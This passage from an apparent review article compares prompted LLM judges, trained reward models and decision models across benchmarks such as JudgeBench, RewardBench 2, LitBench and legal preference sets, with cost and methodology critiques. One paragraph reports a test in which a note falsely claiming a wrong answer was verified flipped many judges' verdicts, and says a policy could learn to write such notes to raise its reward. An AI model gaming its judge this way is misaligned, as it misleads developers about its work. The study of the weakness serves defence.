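with ε set to 0.5. A single criterion, as a vector of length 1, has a rate of ½ ln 5, or 0.80. Adding an exact copy leaves the rate at 0.80, while adding a completely unrelated criterion (a vector at right angles) raises it to ½ ln 9, or 1.10. The program keeps adding whichever criterion raises the rate most and stops when the gain becomes too small.

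After seven batches of ten pairs, new criteria no longer added anything. Xie and colleagues grouped the remaining criteria, about 60, under five headings: factual accuracy, compliance with requirements, clarity, coverage, and fidelity to context. The grouped criteria go into the prompt of a frozen judge.

Xie and colleagues call the method training-free, and it changes no weights. The judge still learns from preferences, because the method uses the 70 labels to select which criteria stay in the prompt.

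The table compares Qwen3-8B judges with the scalar Skywork-Reward-V2 model on the same backbone. The prompted judges had thinking turned on. Each of their verdicts was the majority vote of ten judgments on RewardBench 2 and of five on RewardBench and JudgeBench.

| Judge on Qwen3-8B | RewardBench | RewardBench 2 | RM-Bench | JudgeBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 92.9% | 74.4% | 86.9% | 73.1% | 81.8% |
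| Five labelled pairs in the prompt | 90.2% | 72.6% | 86.8% | 67.7% | 79.3% |
| Hand-written Arena-Hard prompt | 85.6% | 78.9% | 85.9% | 78.6% | 82.3% |
| Learned rubrics | 93.5% | 80.9% | 88.3% | 75.7% | 84.6% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, trained | 93.7% | 78.2% | 82.6% | 73.4% | 82.0% |

With a plain prompt, thinking and voting already brought Qwen3-8B within 0.2 points of the trained model, and the 70 pairs added 2.8 points to that. Xie and colleagues therefore credit the pairs with too much when they stress that 70 pairs outperformed 26 million, about 370,000 times as many.

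The comparison with the trained model also seems to favour the prompted judges, because their totals weight the categories differently. For Qwen3-32B with rubrics, Xie and colleagues report a RewardBench 2 total of 82.3%, but the mean of its six category scores is 79.4%. On RM-Bench, the total is 88.1% and the mean of the four domain scores is 84.2%. Counting every test item equally in the totals would explain both differences. The Skywork scores, however, are category means. If Qwen3-8B's totals fell by similar amounts when averaged by category, its average would be about 83% with rubrics, about 1 point ahead of the trained model, and about 79.5% with the plain prompt, 2.5 points behind it.

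The gain from rubrics looks stable. When Xie and colleagues repeated the procedure with five different samples of pairs, Qwen3-8B's RewardBench 2 score had a standard deviation of only 0.4 points. Checking the criteria against the labels also helped. Without that check, Qwen3-32B scored 2.4 points lower as a judge on RewardBench 2 and 2.0 lower on RM-Bench.

By contrast, Llama-3.1-8B averages 59.4% on the four test sets with a plain prompt, and the same rubrics raise this to only 61.8%, probably because the model isn't capable enough to apply them well. A Skywork-Reward-V2 model with the same backbone averages 90.9%, higher than any prompted judge in the study, including Claude Sonnet 4 (88.9%) and Qwen3-235B (89.3%) with rubrics.

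The quality of the criteria also matters. Kawabata and Sugawara found that rubrics a model wrote for itself, without checks against labels, lowered the average of their trained Tulu judge from 55.0% to 52.8%. Rubrics from the larger Qwen3-32B raised their trained Qwen3-8B judge to about the same level as their own method, which reached 78.5%.

Later work moves closer to ordinary training. *OpenRubrics* (2025) fine-tunes one model to write the rubrics and another to judge with them. Two methods from May 2026 apply learned rubrics to images. *Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026) generates five candidate rubrics per labelled pair and checks whether each supports the label. *AutoRubric-T2I* (2026) fits a weight for each rubric by logistic regression on image preferences. The judge's parameters stay fixed, but the weighted sum of rubric scores is in effect a very small trained reward model.

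### How much the wording matters

Xie and colleagues found that replacing the plain prompt with the hand-written Arena-Hard prompt changed Qwen3-8B's average score by less than half a point, but lowered its RewardBench score by 7 points and raised its JudgeBench score by 5. A prompt can therefore change a model's score on one test substantially without being better in general.

*How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026) systematically varied the judging setup for ten reasoning models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and Kimi K3. In one task, the models rated the sentiment and toxicity of sentences using three prompt lengths and four rating scales. After conversion to a scale from 1 to 7, the judges' average ratings differed from human ratings by only 0.11 points on average. More detailed prompts made almost no difference for sentiment, but they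 reduced the average bias on toxicity from 0.21 to 0.12. Changing the scale alone could shift a judge's bias by up to 0.93 points. A scale from −3 to 3 tended to produce toxicity ratings that were too high, probably because the models interpreted its midpoint, zero, as "neutral".

In the other task, judges were given the reference answers to 600 very hard questions and decided whether other answers were correct. They were right 96.5% of the time on average, and neither the prompt nor the amount of reasoning made much difference. That figure partly measures agreement among the judges, because Vaugrante and Hagendorff took the majority verdict as the correct label wherever at least 90% of the 60 designs agreed. All 60 agreed on 429 questions, so no judge could be wrong on those. The average judge therefore made all 21 of its errors on the other 171 questions and was right on about 88% of them.

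The kind of error changed much more than the number of errors. Vaugrante and Hagendorff define leniency as the share of a judge's errors in which it accepts a wrong answer. Detailed prompts lowered leniency by 28.9 percentage points, and switching models changed it by up to 56.1 points. With 21 errors per judge, the drop from detailed prompts amounts to about six errors changing from wrong acceptances to wrong rejections.

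Less reasoning probably did no harm here because the judges only had to compare an answer with a reference, and because they still reason somewhat at low effort. Without a reference, wording can matter far more, as it did in Naik and colleagues' tests on olympiad proofs.

### What a judgment costs

The methods differ much more in cost than in accuracy. To pick the best of 16 responses, they need:

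| Judge | Model calls | Text written per call |
|---|---|---|
| Scalar reward model | 16 | None |
| Prompted pointwise judge | 16 | A score, with or without reasoning |
| DeepSeek-GRM, 32 votes and filter | 32, plus 32 for the filter | Principles, critiques and scores |
| Lifshitz and colleagues' checks | 96 (MATH) to 224 (code) | Usually a step-by-step check |
| Prompted pairwise judge, all pairs in both orders | 240 | A verdict, with or without reasoning |

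(The DeepSeek-GRM row assumes that the judge reads all 16 responses at once.)

Lifshitz and colleagues measured compute by counting calls. Their method did worse than the reward model with few calls and better with many. But a call that writes a page of checking takes far more compute than a single pass through an 8-billion-parameter scalar model, so their method must need more compute to overtake the reward model than their chart shows.

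Training DeepSeek-GRM-27B took about 35 hours on 128 A100 processors, which is a lot for a developer who needs a few thousand judgments. When a judge is used to train a policy, it must score every response the policy writes, so the time and computation per judgment matter more. Liu and colleagues name the slowness of generative judges as an obstacle to this use, although generating samples in parallel adds little delay.

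A developer can also reserve the judgments that take more computation for hard cases. In Jayarao and colleagues' tests of Qwen3-4B, thinking changed 22.5% of the verdicts on hard chat pairs from wrong to right and 4.0% from right to wrong. On ordinary chat the figures were 2.7% and 1.8%, so the extra computation barely improved accuracy there.

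## General-purpose models against specialised reward models on public benchmarks

Most developers who need a judge either prompt a general-purpose model through a paid service or download a model that someone else has trained to judge. The general-purpose model is usually many times larger and may reason at length before it answers, so a gap in accuracy between the two reflects the combined effect of size, reasoning and training.

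When three widely used benchmarks appeared in 2024 and 2025, the best prompted models and the best reward models scored within about a point of each other on two of them. By late 2026, general-purpose reasoning models were well ahead of reward models on questions with a correct answer.

### How three benchmarks get their labels

To get labels that don't depend on taste, Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4o answer each of a set of difficult questions several times and checked the answers with a program. They kept the questions with at least one right and one wrong answer. The resulting benchmark, *JudgeBench*, has 350 pairs, each containing one right and one wrong answer to the same question. The pairs cover knowledge (154), reasoning (98), mathematics (56) and code (42).

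The scoring rule is stricter for prompted judges than for reward models, because only prompted judges must choose correctly with the two responses shown in both orders. Guessing therefore earns a reward model 50% but a prompted judge only 25%, as Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Foundational Automatic Evaluators*. Tan and colleagues overlook this when they report that a scalar reward model beat its prompted Llama-3.1-8B backbone by 62.3% to 40.9%. If the prompted Llama's verdict changed with the order on 30% of pairs, half credit for those pairs would raise its score to 55.9% and close most of the gap.

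Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, test six skills with 1,865 prompts, most of which ask the judge to find the one good response among four. The labels come from a different source for each skill:

- **Factuality:** two language models must agree on whether a response is accurate.
- **Precise instructions:** a program checks a constraint, such as avoiding the letter "u".
- **Mathematics:** a majority vote among sampled answers suggests the label, and a person checks it.
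- **Safety:** GPT-4o grades the responses against rubrics.
- **Focus:** the worse responses answer a slightly altered version of the prompt.
- **Ties:** people check questions with several right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow.

The third benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), comes from *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) and has two parts. The first uses 16,038 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote between the responses of two anonymous models. For the second, which covers correctness, the researchers sampled 32 responses to each of 2,555 prompts from existing tests and checked the responses with programs.

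The votes partly reflect a preference for longer responses. A rule that always picks the longer response agrees with 59.8% of the votes, slightly more than the trained reward model Nemotron-4-340B-Reward (59.3%).

### The leaders at launch

| Benchmark | Best prompted model | Best reward model |
|---|---|---|
| JudgeBench, October 2024 | o1-preview, 75.4% | Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, 64.3% |
| PPE correctness, October 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 68% | Athene-RM-70B, 69% |
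| PPE human votes, October 2024 | GPT-4o, 67.7% | Athene-RM-70B, 66.6% |
| RewardBench 2, June 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Flash, 77.2% | QRM-Gemma-2-27B, 76.7% |

The clear gap is on JudgeBench, where o1-preview beat the best reward model by 11 points despite the stricter rule. The o1-preview model was one of the first to reason at length before answering. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was not a reasoning model of this kind, scored 64.3%, the same as the best reward model.

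The close results depend on choices that the table doesn't show. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 68% on PPE correctness with the Arena-Hard prompt, which tells the judge to write its own answer first, but 59% with a simpler prompt. Malik and colleagues tried two prompting methods on each general model and reported the better score. Four of the people who built PPE, including Frick, had also worked on Athene, the benchmark's leading reward model.

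### Standings in 2026

*JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, September 2026) and *To Jev or Not to Jev* (Subramanian, November 2026) both tested current general models. Both studies asked these models for only a verdict and a probability, although most of the models could reason privately first. Neither study used JudgeBench's strict rule, so guessing gives 50% on that benchmark in both.

| Judge | Tested | JudgeBench | RewardBench 2, without ties |
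|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5, reasoning | November | 94.7% | 88.5% |
| GPT-5.6, reasoning | November | 93.1% | 87.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra, low reasoning effort | September | 93.1% | 75.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5, low reasoning effort | September | 88.9% | – |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, low reasoning effort | September | 87.4% | – |
| GPT-5.6, no reasoning | November | 84.4% | 82.7% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5, no reasoning | November | 70.1% | 76.2% |
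| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, scalar reward model | September | 71.1% | 79.0% |

On JudgeBench, the scalar reward model scores more than 20 points below the leading models. On RewardBench 2, it scored 4 points above GPT-6 Astra, but Li and colleagues tested only 100 items, so each score has a standard error of about 4 points. It scored 79.3% on the full set, about 9 points below the two leading models' scores on Subramanian's sample of 300.

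The first RewardBench no longer separates prompted language models from trained reward models. The scalar reward model scored 94.0% on 1,500 of its pairs, between Gemini 3.1 Pro (94.3%) and GPT-6 Astra (92.5%).

The most recent pairwise comparison on PPE correctness is from October 2025, when Xu and colleagues reported 87.0% for GPT-5 and 74.4% for FARE-20B, a generative reward model they trained.

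These comparisons leave out some strong reward models. In Xie and colleagues' tests, the Skywork-Reward-V2 model built on Llama-3.1-8B did much better than the Qwen3-8B version. The best reward model may therefore be closer to the leading general models than the table suggests.

### What can inflate a reward model's score

A reward model may have been trained on a benchmark's test prompts. The strongest reward model scored 97% on the mathematics and code pairs of the first RewardBench, while the best reward model on JudgeBench scored 64%. Tan and colleagues suspect contamination, because RewardBench's mathematics pairs come from PRM800K, a dataset that developers often use to train reward models. But JudgeBench's questions are also harder, so the gap in scores alone doesn't prove contamination.

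Malik and colleagues found another sign that some developers may have fitted their reward models to the first version of RewardBench. Scores on the two versions agreed less closely for other developers' models than for the team's own, which had not been tuned to either version. For the second version, the team took about 70% of the prompts from unreleased messages by real users and checked for overlap with 20 common evaluations. These steps protected the benchmark at launch, but the prompts have been public since June 2025.

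Training data can also resemble a benchmark without sharing any questions with it. To build part of FARE's training set, Xu and colleagues sampled up to 20 responses per question, graded them against the known answer, and paired right responses with wrong ones. Tan and colleagues had built JudgeBench in much the same way. Xu and colleagues also made tool-use pairs by inserting errors into correct function calls, and FARE-20B's largest gain over its backbone was on a tool-use benchmark. Such training can teach a real skill, but it makes a high score on the matching benchmark weaker evidence of how well the judge will do elsewhere.

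Choosing a model by its benchmark score adds a further upward bias. Suppose a developer trains 20 versions of a reward model, each with a true accuracy of 70%, tests them on 350 pairs, and releases the one that scores highest. Each score has a standard error of about 2.4 points, and the highest of 20 independent scores is on average 1.9 standard errors above the mean. The released model would therefore score about 74.6%. Similar models make many of the same errors, so the actual inflation would be smaller.

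### What can inflate a general model's score

Much of the general models' lead on JudgeBench comes from reasoning. OpenAI's o3-mini scored 70.6% at low reasoning effort and 80.9% at high. Subramanian found that turning on thinking raised Qwen3.5-4B's score from 65.6% to 84.0%. With thinking on, this prompted 4-billion-parameter model beat the 8-billion-parameter scalar reward model by 13 points, but it took a median of 117 seconds per judgment on a laptop.

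Model size also matters. FARE-20B was trained from gpt-oss-20B, which also comes in a version about six times as large, so one can compare training the small model with prompting the large one.

| Benchmark | gpt-oss-20B, prompted | FARE-20B, trained | gpt-oss-120B, prompted |
|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeBench, both orders right | 59.4% | 64.3% | 70.3% |
| PPE correctness | 71.7% | 74.4% | 77.8% |
| When2Call (tool use) | 61.3% | 76.7% | 70.0% |

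Training on 2.5 million examples raised scores on the first two benchmarks by less than half as much as using the larger model did, but it raised scores on tool use by nearly twice as much.

Large models have an advantage on JudgeBench partly because judging its pairs is nearly the same task as solving its questions. GPT-4o solved 54.6% of the questions and judged 56.6% of the pairs correctly, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 64.6% and judged 64.3% correctly. The wrong answers also come from GPT-4o, so a 2026 model is judging a much weaker model's mistakes. When Tan and colleagues built a second set of pairs from Claude 3.5 Sonnet's responses, Claude's accuracy as a judge fell to 44.8%. General models released since 2024 may also have been trained on the questions and their answers.

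Labels that language models write or filter could favour similar models. RewardBench 2's factuality labels required two language models to agree, which removes responses that are hard for such models to classify. GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 had the highest factuality scores at launch, 82.9% and 82.7%, but the best reward model scored 81.3%. GPT-4o helped to make the safety labels but scored 86.2% as a safety judge, below 15 of the 17 reward models in the published ranking. If this bias exists, it is not strong enough to determine the ranking by itself.

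### Legal preferences

Reward models are less likely to have trained on data similar to a benchmark's when the benchmark covers a new field. For *LegalRewardBench*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) collected 1,331 pairs of responses to tasks in Chinese law, from reciting statutes to drafting indictments. About 30 models wrote the responses. Legal annotators wrote a rubric for each task, and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored the responses against it, except on three task types that a program could score. Law students then checked each pair, and the researchers kept only the pairs where the student agreed with the automatic score.

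This procedure could favour general models, because it removes pairs on which a strong language model and a person disagreed. Huang and colleagues checked whether judges over-prefer their own responses, and found that judges chose their own responses less often than those responses were labelled better. This check can't show whether the labels reflect Gemini's way of judging.

The generative judges saw every pair in both orders, and their score is the average of the two passes. The highest scores were:

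- **Prompted:** Claude Opus 4.7 (86.9%), Claude Opus 4.5 (85.0%) and GPT-5.5 (83.7%).
- **Trained generative:** Qwen3-Nemotron-8B-BRRM (78.3%).
- **Scalar:** Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B (78.1%).

In a blind recheck of 5% of the pairs, people agreed with the automatic label 86.1% of the time, excluding ties. Claude Opus 4.7 therefore matched the labels about as often as a person did.

Huang and colleagues conclude that general models are the more robust choice and that existing reward models transfer less reliably to law. But the top general models are far larger than the reward models, and on a shared backbone the result reverses:

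| Backbone | Prompted | Skywork-Reward-V2 (scalar) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 75.7% | 78.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 67.4% | 70.9% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 56.2% | 71.4% |

General preference training helped even on Chinese law, but on Llama-3.1-8B it helped much less than on public benchmarks. The Skywork model was 3.5 points ahead of the plainly prompted backbone on Chinese law, compared with more than 31 points in Xie and colleagues' tests. Some of the difference may come from the change of language and subject, and some from a close fit between the training data and the public benchmarks.

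Huang and colleagues also trained their own legal reward models. They used GPT-5.2 to score sampled responses against reference answers, then paired the best and worst response to each question as training data. The smaller training set in the table is a subset of the larger one.

| Judge | Qwen3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted | 75.7% | 65.8% |
| Scalar, 6,000 pairs | 68.4% | 73.0% |
| Scalar, 39,000 pairs | 73.0% | 72.6% |
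| Trained generative, 6,000 pairs | 76.2% | 63.8% |
| Trained generative, 39,000 pairs | 79.0% | 70.8% |
| Prompted, with a reference answer | 82.3% | 71.1% |

The paper describes the gains from training as limited and inconsistent. That fits the results on Qwen3-8B, where scalar training hurt performance and only the larger generative run clearly helped. But it understates the results on Qwen2.5-7B, where three of the four trained judges gained 5 to 7 points. As in the general-purpose experiments, the weaker backbone benefited more from training.

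Giving the prompted Qwen3-8B a reference answer helped more than any of the training. But the annotators had used the same reference answers to write their rubrics, so the judge was given part of the basis for the labels. A developer without reference answers can't get this improvement.

### Replacing a prompted judge with a fast decision model

TypeSafe released Jev, a decision model, in September 2026. A decision model reads a text and a question with fixed options, then returns a probability for each option without writing anything. It takes instructions like a prompted judge and answers in one pass like a scalar reward model. Decision models are trained to make choices in general, not necessarily to judge responses. For example, the published training data of Kev-4B, an open decision model, contain no human preferences.

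TypeSafe ran neither of the two studies of Jev as a judge. Li and colleagues are at Carnegie Mellon University, and Subramanian works at Scale AI, which built none of the 14 decision models in the November study.

Jev 1.13's attraction is its low cost. In September, Li and colleagues found that it cost $0.044 per 1,000 judgments, compared with $12.18 for GPT-6 Astra, and had a median response time of 0.15 seconds, compared with 1.89. Jev's accuracy was within about two points of GPT-6 Astra's on tasks that could be judged directly from the text, such as chat quality, refusals and checking an answer against supplied evidence. It trailed on tasks where the judge had to work something out, by 13 points on code, 14 on mathematics and 28 on logic puzzles.

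Subramanian tested a newer version, Jev 1.14, and 13 other decision models. In the table, "with reference" means GPT-5.6 first solved the problem with reasoning, and the decision model then checked whether each response agreed with that solution. The last column covers 180 prompts with a single right answer and shows how often the judge's top choice among 16 PPE responses was correct.

| Judge | JudgeBench | JudgeBench, with reference | RewardBench 2 | PPE, best of 16 |
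|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev 1.14 | 82.3% | 91.4% | 81.7% | 90.8% (with reference) |
| d1-ultra | 84.6% | 93.4% | 86.7% | 90.6% (with reference) |
| Kev-4B | 66.6% | 88.0% | 57.3% | 87.2% (with reference) |
| GPT-5.6, no reasoning | 84.4% | – | 82.7% | 74.4% |
| GPT-5.6, reasoning | 93.1% | – | 87.8% | 91.2% |

On all five benchmarks in that comparison, five of the decision models, including Jev, were statistically indistinguishable from GPT-5.6 without reasoning. Their scores ranged from 6.6 points below GPT-5.6's to 4.3 points above, and the samples of a few hundred items were too small to rule out a true gap of several points. On long inputs, even the strongest decision models trailed GPT-5.6 by 10 to 12 points.

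With a reference answer, Jev is almost as accurate as the reasoning judge, but a general reasoning model has to write the reference. Using Jev with a reference saves the most money when many responses share a prompt. For 16 responses, one reference and 16 calls to Jev cost $0.0051, about a sixteenth of what GPT-5.6 with reasoning cost to judge them itself. For a single pair, the reference accounts for almost the whole cost, and the saving is only about a third. The questions also need to have one right answer. On RewardBench 2, where many prompts have no single right answer, adding a reference lowered Jev's accuracy from 81.7% to 75.4%.

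A decision model can also judge every case first and send the ones it is uncertain about to a stronger judge. Subramanian tested this with Jev first and Claude Opus 5.5 second. On LLMBar, a test of instruction following, the combination scored 90.7% while sending 10% of the pairs to Opus, which scored 91.7% alone. On JudgeBench, the combination scored 92.3%, against 94.4% for Opus alone, but 60% of the cases had to go to Opus. On RewardBench 2, the confidence threshold set on a small development sample failed, and Jev sent no cases to Opus. A developer would therefore need a few hundred labelled examples from the actual task to set the threshold.

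Some decision models are easy to manipulate. Subramanian appended a note to the wrong response saying it had been verified as correct. The note reversed 23.3% of Jev's correct verdicts and 49.0% of Mercury-Decide's. It reversed fewer than 5% for five of the other decision models, including d1-ultra, and at most 2.3% for the large general models. All the judges had instructions to ignore such claims. A policy in training could learn to write notes like this if they raised its reward, so a developer should test for this weakness before using a decision model to supply rewards.

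## Creative writing and web pages, where the label is taste

With enough reasoning, a judge can often work out which of two solutions to a mathematics problem is correct, but it can't work out in the same way which of two competent stories Reddit users liked more, because that depends on the readers' taste. A prompted judge has to infer that taste from what it has learned about people in general, while a reward model can be trained on the readers' own choices.

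### Stories ranked by Reddit votes

Fein, Russo and colleagues (2025), in *LitBench*, collected stories from r/WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum where one user posts a prompt and others answer it with short stories. Of two stories written for the same prompt, the one with more upvotes counts as better. Raw vote totals also reflect luck, length and time of posting, so Fein and colleagues filtered the pairs:

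- Each story needed at least 10 upvotes and a length between 50 words and 2,048 tokens.
- The two vote totals had to differ by at least 25%.
- The winner had to be the later of the two stories. Earlier stories have longer to collect votes, so a later one that overtakes them probably did so because readers preferred it.
- In 65% of the remaining pairs, the winner was the longer story. Fein and colleagues removed pairs until winners were shorter as often as longer.

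This left 43,827 training pairs from before 2023 and 2,480 newer test pairs. One prompt asked for a twist ending in 50 words or fewer. In the winning story, a woman sings behind velvet curtains to applause, then reaches for the shampoo. In the losing story, Satan defeats God in an asylum.

The prompted judges were a stronger baseline than most. They saw each pair of stories in both orders and explained their choice before giving a verdict. Fein and colleagues also wrote six prompts, three of which asked which story would get more upvotes on Reddit, and used 500 labelled pairs to choose the best one for each model family.

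| Judge | Agreement with the votes |
|---|---|
| **Trained on the LitBench pairs** | |
| Llama-8B, scalar (Bradley-Terry) | 78% |
| Qwen-7B, generative, verdict only | just under 78% |
| Generative, reasoning first | 72% |
| **Prompted** | |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 73.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 71.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 70.2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 65.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 59.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 58.1% |

Training raised the 8-billion-parameter Llama model's score by about 20 points, assuming the trained and prompted judges used the same version of Llama. The trained model leads Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which dates from early 2025, by only 5 points, so a current model might match it with only a prompt.

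More training data didn't help unless it was filtered. Fein and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on 395,000 pairs chosen without regard to posting time, and its accuracy levelled off at 65%. With 1.03 million pairs controlled for posting time but not length, accuracy levelled off at 70%, and the model strongly preferred longer stories. Both did worse than the same model trained on the 43,827 filtered pairs, partly because the test pairs went through the same filters.

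In the conference version of the paper, Fein, Russo and colleagues (2026) examined which features of a story win votes. They described each pair of stories by 32 features, such as humour or world-building, and fitted a simple linear model to the votes. Readers tended to favour protagonists who reflect on their feelings, self-referential stories, and witty or dark dialogue. Long explanations of an imaginary world and sustained first-person narration counted against a story. This small model of one audience's tastes predicted 61.2% of held-out votes, slightly more than the prompted Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B did.

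### Borrowed reasoning

The generative judge that reasoned first scored about 6 points lower than the one that answered immediately. Fein and colleagues conclude that reasoning adds noise to judgments of narrative quality. But they trained the reasoning judge to imitate explanations from GPT-4.1, which agreed with the votes only 70.2% of the time when it judged the stories itself. The judge may have learned GPT-4.1's taste along with its reasoning.

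A later experiment in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) supports this explanation. Qwen3-4B was trained to reason about LitBench stories in different ways. Its accuracy was 60.0% before training. Imitating a larger Qwen3 model's reasoning raised this to only 64.7%, while reinforcement learning on its own reasoning raised it to 83.2%. The labels came from a 32-billion-parameter judge trained on the votes, and a model's verdicts are probably easier to predict than real votes, so 83.2% isn't comparable with the 78% above. The gap between the two training methods still suggests that the source of the reasoning matters more than whether the judge reasons. Mahan and colleagues saw a similar problem in general chat when judges learned from explanations they hadn't written.

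### Readers outside Reddit

Fein and colleagues also tested whether their scalar model's choices match other readers' preferences on new stories. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o wrote 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, and the scalar model picked the best and worst for each prompt. Then 46 crowd workers compared the two, with 10 to 13 judging each pair. They preferred the story the model had picked as best 56.4% of the time, according to the 2026 version of the paper. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did no better than chance on these pairs.

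That is a weak result for the trained model too. These are the stories it scored furthest apart out of 64, so the pairs should have been easy if its scores matched the crowd workers' taste. With roughly 460 votes in total, the standard error is at least 2.3 points, and larger if votes on the same pair are correlated.

On other collections of writing, most of the advantage disappeared. An appendix to the 2026 version tests the best LitBench model on five public sets of writing pairs, mostly text by language models and edited drafts. The model was right on 66.8% of the pairs in one small set, but only 47.2% to 53.8% in the other four. Its accuracy over all 4,736 pairs was 52.0%.

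One of those four sets contains 1,959 writing comparisons from Chatbot Arena, which Li and colleagues also used in *EnGRICH*. This allows a direct comparison with the prompted models in that paper:

| Judge | LitBench | Arena writing pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Best model trained on LitBench | 78% | 53.8% |
| Gemma3-12B, prompted | 67.0% | 59.6% |
| Qwen3-4B, prompted | 62.8% | 55.5% |

On the Arena pairs, the trained model scores below both prompted models. The gap with Qwen3-4B is small enough to be due to chance, but the gap with Gemma is not. Training on one audience's votes made the judge better at predicting that audience's votes but no better, and perhaps worse, at predicting another's.

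### General preferences and literary ones

A reward model trained on general preferences faces the same difficulty when it judges creative writing. In *Beyond Correctness*, Ying, Li and colleagues (2025) built WritingPreferenceBench, a benchmark of 1,200 English and 600 Chinese response pairs in genres from poetry to advertising. Twenty language models wrote the responses, and an automatic filter removed those with serious grammatical errors, factual mistakes or clear departures from the prompt. Trained annotators scored the rest from 0 to 3, where 2 means competent but predictable and 3 means original and publishable.

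The abstract reports scores of 52.7% for scalar reward models, 53.9% for prompted judges and 81.8% for generative reward models that write out their reasoning. Ying and colleagues conclude that judging subjective quality may require written reasoning. But the first two figures are averages over many models and both languages, while 81.8% is the score of one model in English.

| Judge | English | Chinese |
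|---|---|---|
| **Scalar reward models** | | |
| RM-Mistral-7B | 62.6% | 55.6% |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 53.1% | 52.0% |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 46.8% | 51.2% |
| AceMath-7B-RM | 46.8% | 53.5% |
| **Trained generative reward models** | | |
| RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B | 81.8% | 73.3% |
| RM-R1-DeepSeek-Qwen-14B | 62.5% | 62.6% |
| RM-R1-DeepSeek-Qwen-7B | 56.8% | 50.3% |
| **Prompted models** | | |
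| Doubao-1.5-Pro | 68.7% | 62.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65.7% | 62.7% |
| Mean of all 14 | 55.5% | 52.0% |

Two discrepancies give good reason to doubt the 81.8%. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling* (2026) reports only 59.8% for the same model on the same English pairs, though its score for RM-R1-DeepSeek-Qwen-7B is within a point of the original. The original table also gives RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B 85.9% on scripts. The other models' scores imply 23 English script pairs, and 85.9% is not a possible score on 23 pairs, since 19 correct verdicts would give 82.6% and 20 would give 87.0%.

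If 59.8% replaces 81.8%, RM-Mistral-7B, a scalar model, has the highest English score of the trained judges by a tenth of a point, and two prompted models beat every trained one. Most of the evidence that reasoning judges are better at judging writing then disappears.

Even if the 81.8% were right, the comparison wouldn't isolate the effect of reasoning. The RM-R1 judges are built on Qwen models, while RM-Mistral and the two Skywork models are built on Mistral, Llama and Gemma. Ying and colleagues don't compare the judges' training data, and they didn't test the underlying Qwen models as prompted judges. One of the four scalar models, AceMath, was trained to judge mathematics. Its English scores are identical to those of Skywork's Gemma model in seven of eight genres, so one of the two rows is almost certainly a copying error.

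The scalar models' training data explain their low scores more simply than their architecture does. General preference data mostly train a judge to prefer responses that are correct, helpful, complete and well organised. Once a filter has removed the faulty responses, those qualities do little to distinguish an original story from a predictable one. Some of them may even count against a response, since the annotators' guidelines place text with a subheading on every paragraph in the second-lowest category. Many reward models have learned to favour that formatting in chat.

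LitBench supports this explanation, because a scalar model trained on the right votes was the most accurate judge there. In Zhou and Li's test, where the request describes what the reader wants, the best scalar model also did slightly better on writing than on reasoning, even though the writing responses were the longest, averaging 1,454 tokens. A controlled test would train a scalar model on the ratings of WritingPreferenceBench's annotators, which Ying and colleagues did not do.

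The responses were less closely matched in length than the paper's description suggests. The preferred English responses average 1,450 words and the rejected ones 840, although the medians are closer, at 962 and 792. A judge that always picked the longer response might therefore have beaten several of the models in the table.

Some reward models transfer to stories. *StoryAlign* tests whether a judge can pick the story people prefer out of four. The best existing reward model was right 66.3% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. The researchers considered this too low and trained their own model on roughly 100,000 pairs of stories.

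*Curiosity-Driven LLM-as-a-judge for Personalized Creative Judgment* (2025) trained a Qwen model with only half a billion parameters to predict individual annotators' judgments of stories. The model beat a prompted GPT-5 on every measure except precision. GPT-5 saw only one example of each annotator's judgments and answered "no" too often, so a prompt with more examples might have narrowed the gap.

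### Votes on web pages

Taste matters for web pages too, but people also judge whether a page works, which is hard to tell from its code. *Interaction-as-a-Judge* tests judges on 6,858 pairs of pages from Arena, the company that runs Chatbot Arena. Users asked for a website, tried two versions by unnamed models, and voted for one. The dataset excludes ties and keeps only votes from people who spent between one and ten minutes on the pages.

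The trained judge is a scalar reward model built on Qwen3.5-9B and trained on 20,160 earlier votes from the same site. The prompted judges are Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna. All the judges received the code, alone or with a screenshot. In a third condition, they also received a record of an AI agent using each page for up to 30 steps, clicking buttons, filling in forms or playing the game.

| Evidence | Gemini 3 Flash, prompted | Qwen3.5-9B, trained on votes |
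|---|---|---|
| Code | 65.6% | 69.7% |
| Code and screenshot | 67.6% | – |
| Code, screenshot and record of use | 69.1% | 70.8% |

(The paper's introduction gives 68.2% and 70.2% for the reward model, probably from a version that read only the main code file.)

The reward model's lead shrinks from 4.1 points to 1.7 when both judges have the record of use. If exactly one judge is right on a quarter of the pairs, the standard error of the lead is about 0.6 points, so the 1.7-point lead is probably real but small. GPT-5.6 Luna already judged well from the code alone, and neither the screenshot nor the record improved its accuracy significantly.

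The reward model depended less on the record of use than Gemini did, perhaps because it had learned from the votes which kinds of code tend to produce pages that users like. When trained on the record alone, without the code, it still scored 69.0%.

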